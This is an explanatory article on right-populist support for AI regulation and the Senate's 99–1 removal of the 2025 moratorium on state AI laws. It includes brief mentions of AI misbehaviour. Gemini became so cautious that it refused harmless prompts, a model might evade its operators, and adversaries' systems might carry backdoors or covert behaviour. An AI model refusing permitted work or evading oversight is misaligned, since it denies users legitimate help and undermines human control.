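# Right-populist support for AI regulation and the 2025 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws

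## Why many conservatives came to see AI safety as censorship

In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws for ten years. Conservatives and populists led most of the revolt against it. Four weeks earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary in a Republican administration, had taken the word "safety" out of the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and complained of censorship under the guise of national security. Republican leaders treated AI safety as a cover for censorship, yet the people who saved state AI regulation came from the same party, and some of them later called for federal testing of powerful AI systems or a ban on building anything more intelligent than humans. Much of the explanation is that the censorship charge began in quarrels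 over social media, reached AI through the politics of chatbots, and had little to do with the danger that AI might kill large numbers of people.

That danger is catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage through weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control. For example, a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or evade the people running it. The worry is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Superintelligence is a further stage, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Speech policy is a separate subject that covers rules or pressure about what platforms and AI systems may say, show or remove. A law can make a company test whether its model helps with nerve agents without regulating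 the opinions the model expresses. Preemption, the legal device behind the moratorium, is the overriding of state law by federal law. It can affect both subjects, because a broad enough clause overrides a state's rules on testing models for weapons risks along with its rules on political bias.

### Two wings and one grievance

Donald Trump's coalition included two groups with very different goals for technology policy. The populist right distrusts large companies and elites and puts workers, families, faith and nation first. Its members include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the conservative activist Rachel Bovard and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts *War Room*. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want fast AI development and few rules. Its best-known figures include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom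 Trump appointed as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar". Elon Musk is hard to place because he owns an AI company but backed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI.

The two wings don't much like each other. When the technology writer Jon Stokes asked Bovard about the investor Peter Thiel in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Bovard replied, "I don't like Peter Thiel being at the head of my coalition." Bannon raised with Stokes the broader question of whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country.

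They shared a grievance about speech. *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* is the journalist Timothy B. Lee's conversation from 16 December 2024 with Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America who knows Republican Washington well. Askonas described near-universal agreement in the party that companies such as Google and Facebook should face serious limits on their power to censor ordinary Americans' political views. Republicans agreed far less on breaking those companies up, he said. Asked about AI threats, Askonas guessed that the incoming vice president, JD Vance, would rank China first, censorship second and the economy third, with perhaps a few more items before "AI safety".

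Askonas is only one source, and a partisan one who counted himself among those "opposed to AI safety", but his account explains much of the puzzle. He thought right-wing lawmakers were driven mainly by "remorse or regret for the social media era", and that they viewed AI in terms of two concerns from that era, political censorship and the safety of children. The same regret could make a legislator suspicious of a federal office that tests chatbots and keen on a state law that protects teenagers from them.

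### From Facebook posts to Gemini

The dispute over platforms reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials, alleging that the government violated the First Amendment by pressuring platforms to suppress their speech. On 26 June 2024 the justices rejected the suit by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, they ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to seek the order they wanted, so the court did not decide whether the officials had violated the Constitution.

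In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices". But it also found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and that the record lacked specific findings about what caused any particular removal. Amy Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote for the majority, saw no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions.

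Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, saw a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General was still quoting after the case had ended. In a footnote to his dissent (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), Alito cited Republican investigators in the House for the claim that Facebook began demoting posts that supported the theory that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) announced their findings that May. The investigators described a monthslong White House campaign against Facebook, Google and Amazon, and wrote that by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in direct response to the administration's criticism.

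So the allegation had substance. Officials pressed the companies and the companies changed their rules, although the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. The lab-leak example is especially relevant to AI safety because the suppressed opinion was itself a worry about dangerous research. The suit closed in March 2026, when the Justice Department agreed to a decree that bars three agencies from coercing social media companies into removing content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. Particle News reported that the decree runs for ten years and protects only the named plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts. Because Trump's Justice Department signed it and no court ruled on the First Amendment question, the decree adds little to the evidence about what happened in 2021.

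*Murthy* did not concern AI models or catastrophic risk, but it was linked to AI through one of the three agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In a document hostile to the agency, the Senate Commerce Committee recalled that Congress had created CISA with wide bipartisan support to protect national security, and called it an "unaccountable censorship agency" after its work on social media. The committee advised members considering new AI agencies to bear that history in mind.

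In February 2024, Google gave conservatives who saw AI safety as censorship an example to cite. Users found that the new image generator in its Gemini chatbot drew historical figures as people of the wrong race. Critics were right that the pictures were inaccurate, and they blamed progressive politics built into the product. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and explained why Google had switched off images of people three weeks after launch. Engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious over time that it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan describes a company overcorrecting its own product, and he mentions neither government involvement nor an attempt to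 prevent a disaster.

The episode still hurt the reputation of the word "safety", because companies use the same stage of training to stop a chatbot from helping with crimes and to settle how it talks about race or sex. In this stage, called fine-tuning, people write sample answers and rate the output of a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text in a longer first stage. Raghavan described the guard against violent and sexually explicit pictures and the push to show a range of people as parts of the same tuning work. Stokes compares choosing the material for fine-tuning to a fight over a religious canon. He quotes OpenAI researchers who conceded that their method fitted a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the researchers and the workers they had hired to rate answers. Conservatives who had just seen Gemini's pictures of the Founding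 Fathers might reasonably want to know who those people were.

### The charge becomes policy

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff combined the platform and chatbot grievances in a report of 18 December 2024, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They alleged that the Biden administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech, by pressing developers over bias and misinformation and by working with foreign governments, including Britain's, that did the same. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, had promised research on all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the extreme case of "humanity losing control of AI completely". The committee's staff quoted that sentence without its ending, which made a body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities look like an office for policing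 opinion.

The shortened quotation was misleading, but the full sentence still leaves the British open to criticism. Their ministers had put misinformation and the loss of human control in the same remit, and they reported a partnership with the American institute in the same announcement. Anyone who feared that the two subjects would be handled together could cite an official text.

The staff report did not represent the views of all House Republicans either. A day earlier, a bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had published a 253-page report on AI policy with 89 recommendations to Congress. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) asked a range of experts to comment on it in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

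Vance took the argument abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first summit in that series, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI *Safety* Summit. According to the transcript in the *Spectator*, Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He was alleging timidity more than censorship. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four priorities from the speech: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and pursuing growth that favours workers. The list treats bias and regulation separately and does not include catastrophic risk. Wesley Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025)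 quotes Vance's caveat that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Admirers of Vance's speech treated the complaints as one anyway. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting European regulation that was "risk-averse, speech-limiting" and precautionary.

Lutnick made the accusation outright on 3 June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He declared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement gives no example of the institute censoring anything. Under the statement, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable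 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are catastrophic risks, or a large part of them. CAISI's listed tasks don't include bias or misinformation. They also include no general mention of humans losing control of AI; the nearest thing is a search for backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' systems.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion article for a Harvard audience, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The weapons testing supports MacKenzie's view, while the omission of loss of control supports Carvao's, as does a new duty to guard against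 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, 2025). *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) gives three examples without naming any product. One is plainly Gemini, with its altered images of popes and Vikings. The others are a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people and a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order mentions no other catastrophe, and it uses the phrase "existential threat" to describe what diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes pose to reliable AI.

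The order's legal effect is mild. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing, for example, its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. National security systems can get exceptions, and Trump said he was not eager to regulate what private customers buy. The order is still speech policy, because it uses federal money to influence what AI systems say. A defender would answer that a buyer may choose its goods and that neutrality is the opposite of censorship. But that defense depends on trusting the officials who decide what counts as neutral, and the dispute had been about whether to trust officials.

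### What the charge gets right

Askonas distinguished two meanings of "control". Engineers may want AI systems that do as their users ask and don't behave in unexpected, harmful ways. He had no objection to work on this research problem. Others want to control AI as a technology, which requires a political framework with power over whoever builds it. He called this second project "terrifying" and cited as precedents central planning, which grew out of nineteenth-century efforts to master industrial change, and American nuclear regulation, which in his view destroyed nuclear energy in the name of saving it.

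Control over AI development could easily become control over speech. If government had to approve or supervise every frontier model, only a few companies could build one, and each would depend on the goodwill of officials. A company would then find it hard to refuse an official who called about misinformation, even if Congress had written the law with nerve agents in mind. Askonas thought that something like this had nearly happened. He repeated Andreessen's account of a meeting in May 2024, at which the Biden administration supposedly told the investor that only a small number of companies would be allowed to build advanced AI, in partnership with the government. That is second-hand testimony from an interested party. There is better evidence that the meaning of "AI safety" changed. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and the other interviewer in the conversation, said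 that the Biden administration had "overloaded" the term with anti-discrimination policy, and that its own documents left no doubt about it. Stokes also suspects that the big AI companies play up danger to win rules that keep smaller rivals out, a complaint that grew stronger in the disputes of 2026.

Anyone who accepts the history of CISA has to take this argument seriously. An agency's founding purpose does little to constrain what later officials do with it, and safety researchers' good intentions don't help. But the argument proves less than its proponents want it to. The White House put pressure on Facebook and Amazon without any licensing scheme or safety institute, so blocking AI safety law would not have prevented it. The power to test whether models can help with biological weapons is also very different from the power to approve models, and CAISI's agreements with developers are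 voluntary. The history supports suspicion of broad discretion over AI companies, whichever party holds it, but doesn't show that testing for weapons leads to policing opinions.

Ball asked whether Republicans might accept a narrower field of AI safety research, perhaps called "AI security", in which scientists would study how AI systems behave and how to keep them under their users' control. Askonas saw plenty of room for such work, thought federal science agencies could play a useful role in it, and called "rescuing it from some of the more political versions of AI safety" an important task.

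### Three kinds of separation

Separating AI safety from speech policy can mean several things, the simplest of which is keeping them apart in the text of a law. A statute does this if it deals with weapons, infrastructure and loss of control, and gives officials no say over bias, misinformation or lawful opinion. The work programme that Lutnick gave CAISI meets this standard, but the British institute's 2023 remit does not. Drafting can achieve this much, though a vague clause about "harmful" output could undo it.

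Separation in the coalition is about who backs the law. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, July 2025) described how the advocates of maximum speed around Sacks had pushed aside two camps from the Biden years: experts on algorithmic fairness, and researchers who warned of existential risk. The camps had often disagreed about priorities and tone, but both wanted guardrails, and they lost influence together. Even a flawlessly worded bill may fall to the censorship backlash, in which conservatives oppose AI safety work as more policing of online speech, if Republicans remember its sponsors from the misinformation fights. By contrast, a conservative senator with no such past may put child safety, political bias and weapons testing into one bill and lose little support on the right.

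Separating AI safety from censorship also depends on what the public, and the politicians who answer to it, take the words to mean. Vance listed bias and regulation separately, but R Street's writer still heard one complaint. Lutnick kept the weapons tests and dropped the name, which suggests that he thought the name caused much of the harm. Supporters of a law have the least control over this kind of separation, which is also the hardest to observe. Anyone can check a bill's wording or sponsors in an afternoon, but perception shows up only in polls, elections and how politicians talk when somebody proposes the next rule.

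## What the moratorium on state AI laws would have done

The moratorium would have applied to state AI laws on subjects as different as catastrophic risk and speech. One sentence in the House bill would have stopped Colorado from policing discrimination by algorithms, Montana from letting candidates sue over deepfakes, and New York from imposing safety rules on frontier models. Republicans redrafted that sentence five times in seven weeks, mostly to get it past a Senate budget rule. Only the last draft, of 29 June 2025, listed subjects on which states could keep their laws.

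### The House ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first version of the moratorium in May 2025 as section 43201 of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Before the House passed the bill on 22 May, Republicans narrowed the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025).

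The ban applied to much more than chatbots. It defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Iskandar Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that this could cover social media algorithms and parts of ordinary privacy law. Haykel was unsure whether the ban would cover a Texas statute that lets people opt out of automated profiling. States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, pointed out that few legislatures would bother to pass a law they could not enforce.

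The moratorium's exceptions were narrower than they looked. Its text, reprinted in full in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), let a state enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to clear the way for AI or to speed up permits for it. The exceptions also covered laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable. Haykel took these as separate exceptions, but the drafters had joined them with "and". On a literal reading, a law had to meet every test, and an ordinary consumer-protection statute would have failed because its purpose is not to promote AI. The law professor Gabriel Weil also found no support in the text for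 the claim that the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws (*The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, 2025).

### Why a ban became a funding condition

The House can pass a flat ban by simple majority. In the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure that Congress created in 1974, lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Its main limit is the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of those bills. Weil explains that a provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that the change must not be "merely incidental" to its other effects. Any senator may object to a provision that fails this test. The presiding officer then rules, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian,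 the Senate's nonpartisan expert on its rules. Overturning the ruling takes 60 votes.

The House ban fitted this test badly, since stopping New York from regulating chatbots neither raises nor spends federal money. Weil compared it with a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants, two Democratic proposals that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021 even though they affected the budget much more directly. Under the Byrd rule, a provision with no budgetary effect of its own can still stay in a bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. Weil thought the House text did not meet this condition, since the Commerce Department could upgrade its computers without suspending state AI laws.

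Attaching the moratorium to a grant was more promising, because a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws would then be a condition of federal spending. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed this on 5 June. His text, included in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), moved the moratorium into the law behind the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. It added $500 million to the fund, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and cut off new money to any state that broke the moratorium. It also left out the House's exception for criminal penalties.

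The Senate version was still a ban, as Nicole Alvarez pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* (2025), an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The clause that forbade enforcement applied to every "eligible entity", which meant every state, whether or not it took any money, and the funding clauses only added a penalty.

By 21 June, when the parliamentarian cleared it, the drafters had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. It now bound only states to which the government committed BEAD money after the bill became law. The drafters also set aside $25 million for contracts with suppliers of AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that this funding had helped the provision survive, as had a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) finding that parts of the section would have a small effect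 on the budget.

Cruz published the text on 25 June. The next day, the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite because senators could not agree on which money the moratorium covered, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). She approved it again on 27 June, on condition that the moratorium applied only to the new $500 million, according to an announcement by Senate Democrats reported in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

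Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the clause still had a second defect. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they argued that it was still worded as a prohibition on states, so an AI company could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. Courts had allowed such suits under the Airline Deregulation Act, which uses similar language. They argued that the terms of a grant can include a promise by the state but can't give companies that aren't party to the grant a right to sue.

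### $500 million or $42 billion

In the last week of June, Cruz and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state stood to lose. Cruz said the pause was voluntary and affected only the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it put the whole BEAD programme's funding at risk. Divided equally among the fifty states, the new money comes to about $10 million each, and the older BEAD fund to about $850 million. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* judged that states might forgo the smaller sum in order to regulate AI, but that giving up the larger one would be "a much bigger ask".

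The wording of 25 June supports Cantwell. One clause restricted only money that the government committed after the bill became law, but another changed BEAD's existing rules on taking money back. It would have let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the pause, with no limit on which funds or when the state had won them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that this "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. A state that accepted a small share of the new money and later enforced a law the moratorium barred, even by accident, could have lost its entire broadband grant. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, made the same argument, warning that "even one dollar" of new money would bring a state under the moratorium.

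A state that refused the new money was at less risk but could still lose existing grants. The Commerce Department could already withdraw grants for waste or poor performance, and Bullock and Arnold thought that a state which lost money this way could get it back only by accepting the pause. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), Adam Conner and Alvarez of the Center for American Progress described other ways the department could pressure states. For example, every state would have to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, and the department could delay action on a state's final spending plan until the state accepted the pause.

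Cruz's office responded to reporters that the government had already committed all the older money to the states, and that the CBO had confirmed that the pause applied only to the new $500 million (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). But on 6 June the department had voided every final plan it had approved, and the states had not yet received any BEAD funds, according to Reason's *The Senate Is One Step Closer To Passing a 10-Year Moratorium*.

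The rewrite of 27 June narrowed the risk, although experts disagreed about how far. The Center for American Progress found that it dealt with nearly every problem Conner and Alvarez had raised about the older funds, but Arnold and Bullock considered their objections still relevant on 30 June. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), published by Broadband Breakfast that day, reported that Cruz's own office accepted that a state which took the extra money could have its BEAD funding rescinded. A state would therefore have accepted the terms for a share of $500 million, and risked its share of $42.45 billion if it broke them. Cantwell also claimed that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could force states to accept by rejecting any broadband plan that left out the new money. That was a prediction about how he would use his discretion, and the rewritten text doesn't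 settle it.

Lutnick gave Cantwell reason to worry when he posted, on the day Cruz published the supposedly optional version, that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". As Conner and Alvarez noted, an optional programme can't do that. If New York or California turned down its share of the new money, its laws would stay in force. Either the pressure on states came from the older fund, or the pause would have missed the states its supporters complained about most. Cruz's home state, Texas, would have faced the choice too. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a broad AI law Governor Greg Abbott had just signed would probably put the state's money in jeopardy.

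### Three state laws under each version

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law, protects a person's voice, real or simulated, against unauthorised use. A Minnesota proposal would bar minors from using companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, for "recreational purposes". New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed, would put safety requirements on frontier models. The moratorium would have treated them as follows.

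| Version | ELVIS Act | Minnesota chatbot bill | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May: all states, ten years | Doubtful; any part with a criminal penalty survives | Blocked, except any part with a criminal penalty | Blocked, except any part with a criminal penalty |
| Senate Commerce, 5 June: all states on a plain reading, ten years | Doubtful; no exception for criminal penalties | Blocked | Blocked |
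| "Temporary pause", 21–27 June: states that take new money, ten years | Disputed; Cruz said it was safe | Blocked | Blocked |
| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June: states that take new money, five years | Subject named, but probably still blocked | Subject named, but probably still blocked | Subject not named; blocked |

It was unclear from the start whether the moratorium would override the ELVIS Act, and Cantwell listed it only among the laws that it could "possibly" override. A defender could argue that the Act is an ordinary publicity law because it applies however a voice is copied. A company could reply that nearly all the cost falls on AI makers.

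The amendment of 29 June, which came out of a short-lived deal between Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Cruz, was Blackburn's attempt to settle the matter. It cut the pause to five years and gave examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes the list, which covers unfair or deceptive practices; child online safety; child sexual abuse material; rights of publicity; a person's name, image, voice or likeness; and common law (rules judges have built up in past cases). But the clause requires these laws to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

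Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published the same night, read that condition as applying to everything on the list. They cited a comma that separates the condition from the items before it. They also relied on common sense, since common law applies to everybody and is unlikely to burden AI more than other things, whereas the ELVIS Act burdens hardly anyone outside AI. They concluded that the amendment would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

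The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues instead that the moratorium had always exempted general laws and that the amendment merely named a few of them. It predicts that abuse would come from the states, which would "contort" the exception to regulate AI under another name. Arnold and Bullock's reading of the wording is more convincing, because the drafters must have included the condition about burdens to exclude something. Even if R Street was right, a company could have sued Tennessee to test the exemption.

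Minnesota's bill had a weaker claim to protection. It dealt with child safety, which was on the list, but it applied only to chatbots and so was hardly a general law. The committee's Democrats counted it among the proposals the amendment would block, along with a New York bill requiring chatbot companies to give out a suicide hotline number when a conversation turns to self-harm. The Democrats also warned, less convincingly, that the amendment would override robocall laws dating back as far as 1981, although a simple autodialler uses no machine learning or statistical modelling.

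People on both sides thought the moratorium could affect the RAISE Act. Haykel thought that both the House and Senate texts would curb it. Adam Thierer of R Street, who supported the moratorium, told Reason that the act was a prime example of a "costly mandate" that the moratorium could cover. The 29 June amendment shortened the moratorium but did not otherwise help the act, because a law written for frontier models is not a general law and the amendment's list of protected subjects did not include weapons, infrastructure or loss of control. The last version therefore contained a disputed exemption for laws about likeness and children, but none for laws about catastrophic risk. The wording does not suggest hostility to catastrophic-risk laws in particular, because AI-specific rules on hiring, insurance and rents got no exemption either. The drafters had protected the subjects that mattered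 to a senator whose vote they wanted.

R Street's point about general laws is fair for many everyday harms. A victim of AI-assisted fraud could have sued under ordinary law, though the trade union federation AFL-CIO warned in a statement released by the Senate Commerce Committee that the June amendment subjected even common-law claims to the test of "undue or disproportionate burden". For catastrophic risks, lawsuits are a poor substitute for frontier-safety laws. Those laws are meant to make companies take precautions before anyone dies, and a company that had caused mass death might not have enough money to pay the damages.

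### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium pointed out that an AI model reaches customers in every state at once, so if New York sets requirements for it, the developer may have to meet them everywhere. In a one-page summary included in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), Cruz argued that no single state should have "the power to set AI rules for the entire country". The conservative Club for Growth singled out California and Colorado in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI*. Republicans in Washington didn't want Democratic legislatures writing national policy.

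The patchwork of state AI laws was real, though smaller than some of the moratorium's supporters suggested. R Street wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but most of these were bills. Reason reported that states considered 635 bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100 of them, and that another 1,000 were proposed in 2025. According to the Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate’s AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 170 existing laws, in all fifty states, that the pause would probably override. Republican-led states had passed some of these laws. Alabama had made it a crime to distribute deceptive AI-generated campaign material, and Utah required some businesses to disclose when a customer was talking to an AI.

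The case for the moratorium was most sympathetic when it concerned small firms. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, told senators that complying with many sets of state rules "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, agreed that a national standard would help smaller companies. The most concrete estimate of the cost, cited by Reason, comes from California's privacy agency, which predicted that its own draft rule on automated decisions would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and lead to the loss of about 126,000 jobs by 2030. That is a serious objection to California's privacy rule, but not to the RAISE Act, because few small firms build frontier models. The concern about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for frontier models, since one state's rule on them is most likely to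 bind the whole country, but the companies that build them can also best afford lawyers.

Supporters also invoked China. R Street warned that too many state rules would make it harder for American firms to compete with Chinese ones, and Lutnick called the provision essential for staying ahead of the country's adversaries. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, combined this argument with a conservative one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position" and wanted a "moderate and innovation-friendly" federal system of regulation to help the United States win the AI race. Nobody in the committee's collection of supporting statements estimated how much a frontier-safety law would slow American companies, so the argument about China rested mainly on the general point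 that rules take time and money to follow.

The bill did not contain the federal system that Sacks described. Weil thought its most radical feature was that Congress would have overridden state rules on privacy, public safety and critical infrastructure without putting any substantial federal policy in their place, and he could find no precedent for that on such a scale. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended the pause, arguing that it favored getting regulation "right over getting it fast". Haykel conceded that one national rulebook could save small companies a good deal of money. But the bill did not require Congress to write one during the ten years, and the companies that had lobbied for the moratorium would have had less reason to ask for one.

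Many conservatives rejected Sacks's idea of small government. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, objected that the moratorium would restrict states' ability to protect their citizens from AI. Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator in South Carolina, told MultiState that he did not want to rely on the federal government to protect his children. *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane 2025) made the same argument to Fox News readers. These critics thought small government meant leaving the states alone, so they objected to a federal order to stop enforcing state laws even if it reduced the total number of rules.

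Some people who wanted to stop states from regulating AI had doubts about the method. Thierer would have preferred preemption to a condition on grants, but preemption would have needed 60 votes. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics supported a ten-year moratorium in principle, but warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) that tying it to broadband could undermine innovation in both fields.

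## How the Senate came to vote 99–1

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium before most of its opponents had noticed it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed the idea in 2024, and Ted Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with fifty sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). House Republicans then put the moratorium into the roughly 940-page One Big Beautiful Bill, which they passed 215 to 214 (The Deep Dive, *State Lawmakers Push Back on Trump AI Regulation Ban*).

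Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of Trump's best-known allies in Congress, cast one of the 215 votes for the bill. On 3 June she wrote on X that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". If she had voted against the bill, it would have failed unless her party's leaders had found somebody else to switch. She promised to vote against it when it came back from the Senate if it still contained the moratorium. The fullest account of what followed is Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge. It dates the interest of pro-Trump media from Greene's admission.

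### Letters from the states

State attorneys general had already written to Congress in May. Published counts of the signers differ. Nguyen gives 37, but 40 is the better figure. MacKenzie used it in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* within weeks of the letter, and Cantwell's staff repeated it on the night of the vote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The lower number may leave out signers from outside the fifty states.

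On the day of Greene's post, 260 state legislators from all fifty states sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. According to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*, they were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The lead authors were Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who did not trust Washington to protect his children, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota. StateScoop reported that the legislators wanted to keep the power to protect residents from deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

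Republican legislators also objected to the length of the ban. Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology" at an online session that Pluribus News covered. The timing made matters worse in Texas, where the legislature meets every two years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, told the journalist Nicky Woolf that she had heard of the moratorium only after the session had ended. The legislature could not have responded until 2027. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes her first reaction: "wait a minute, we just passed important legislation that will protect children".

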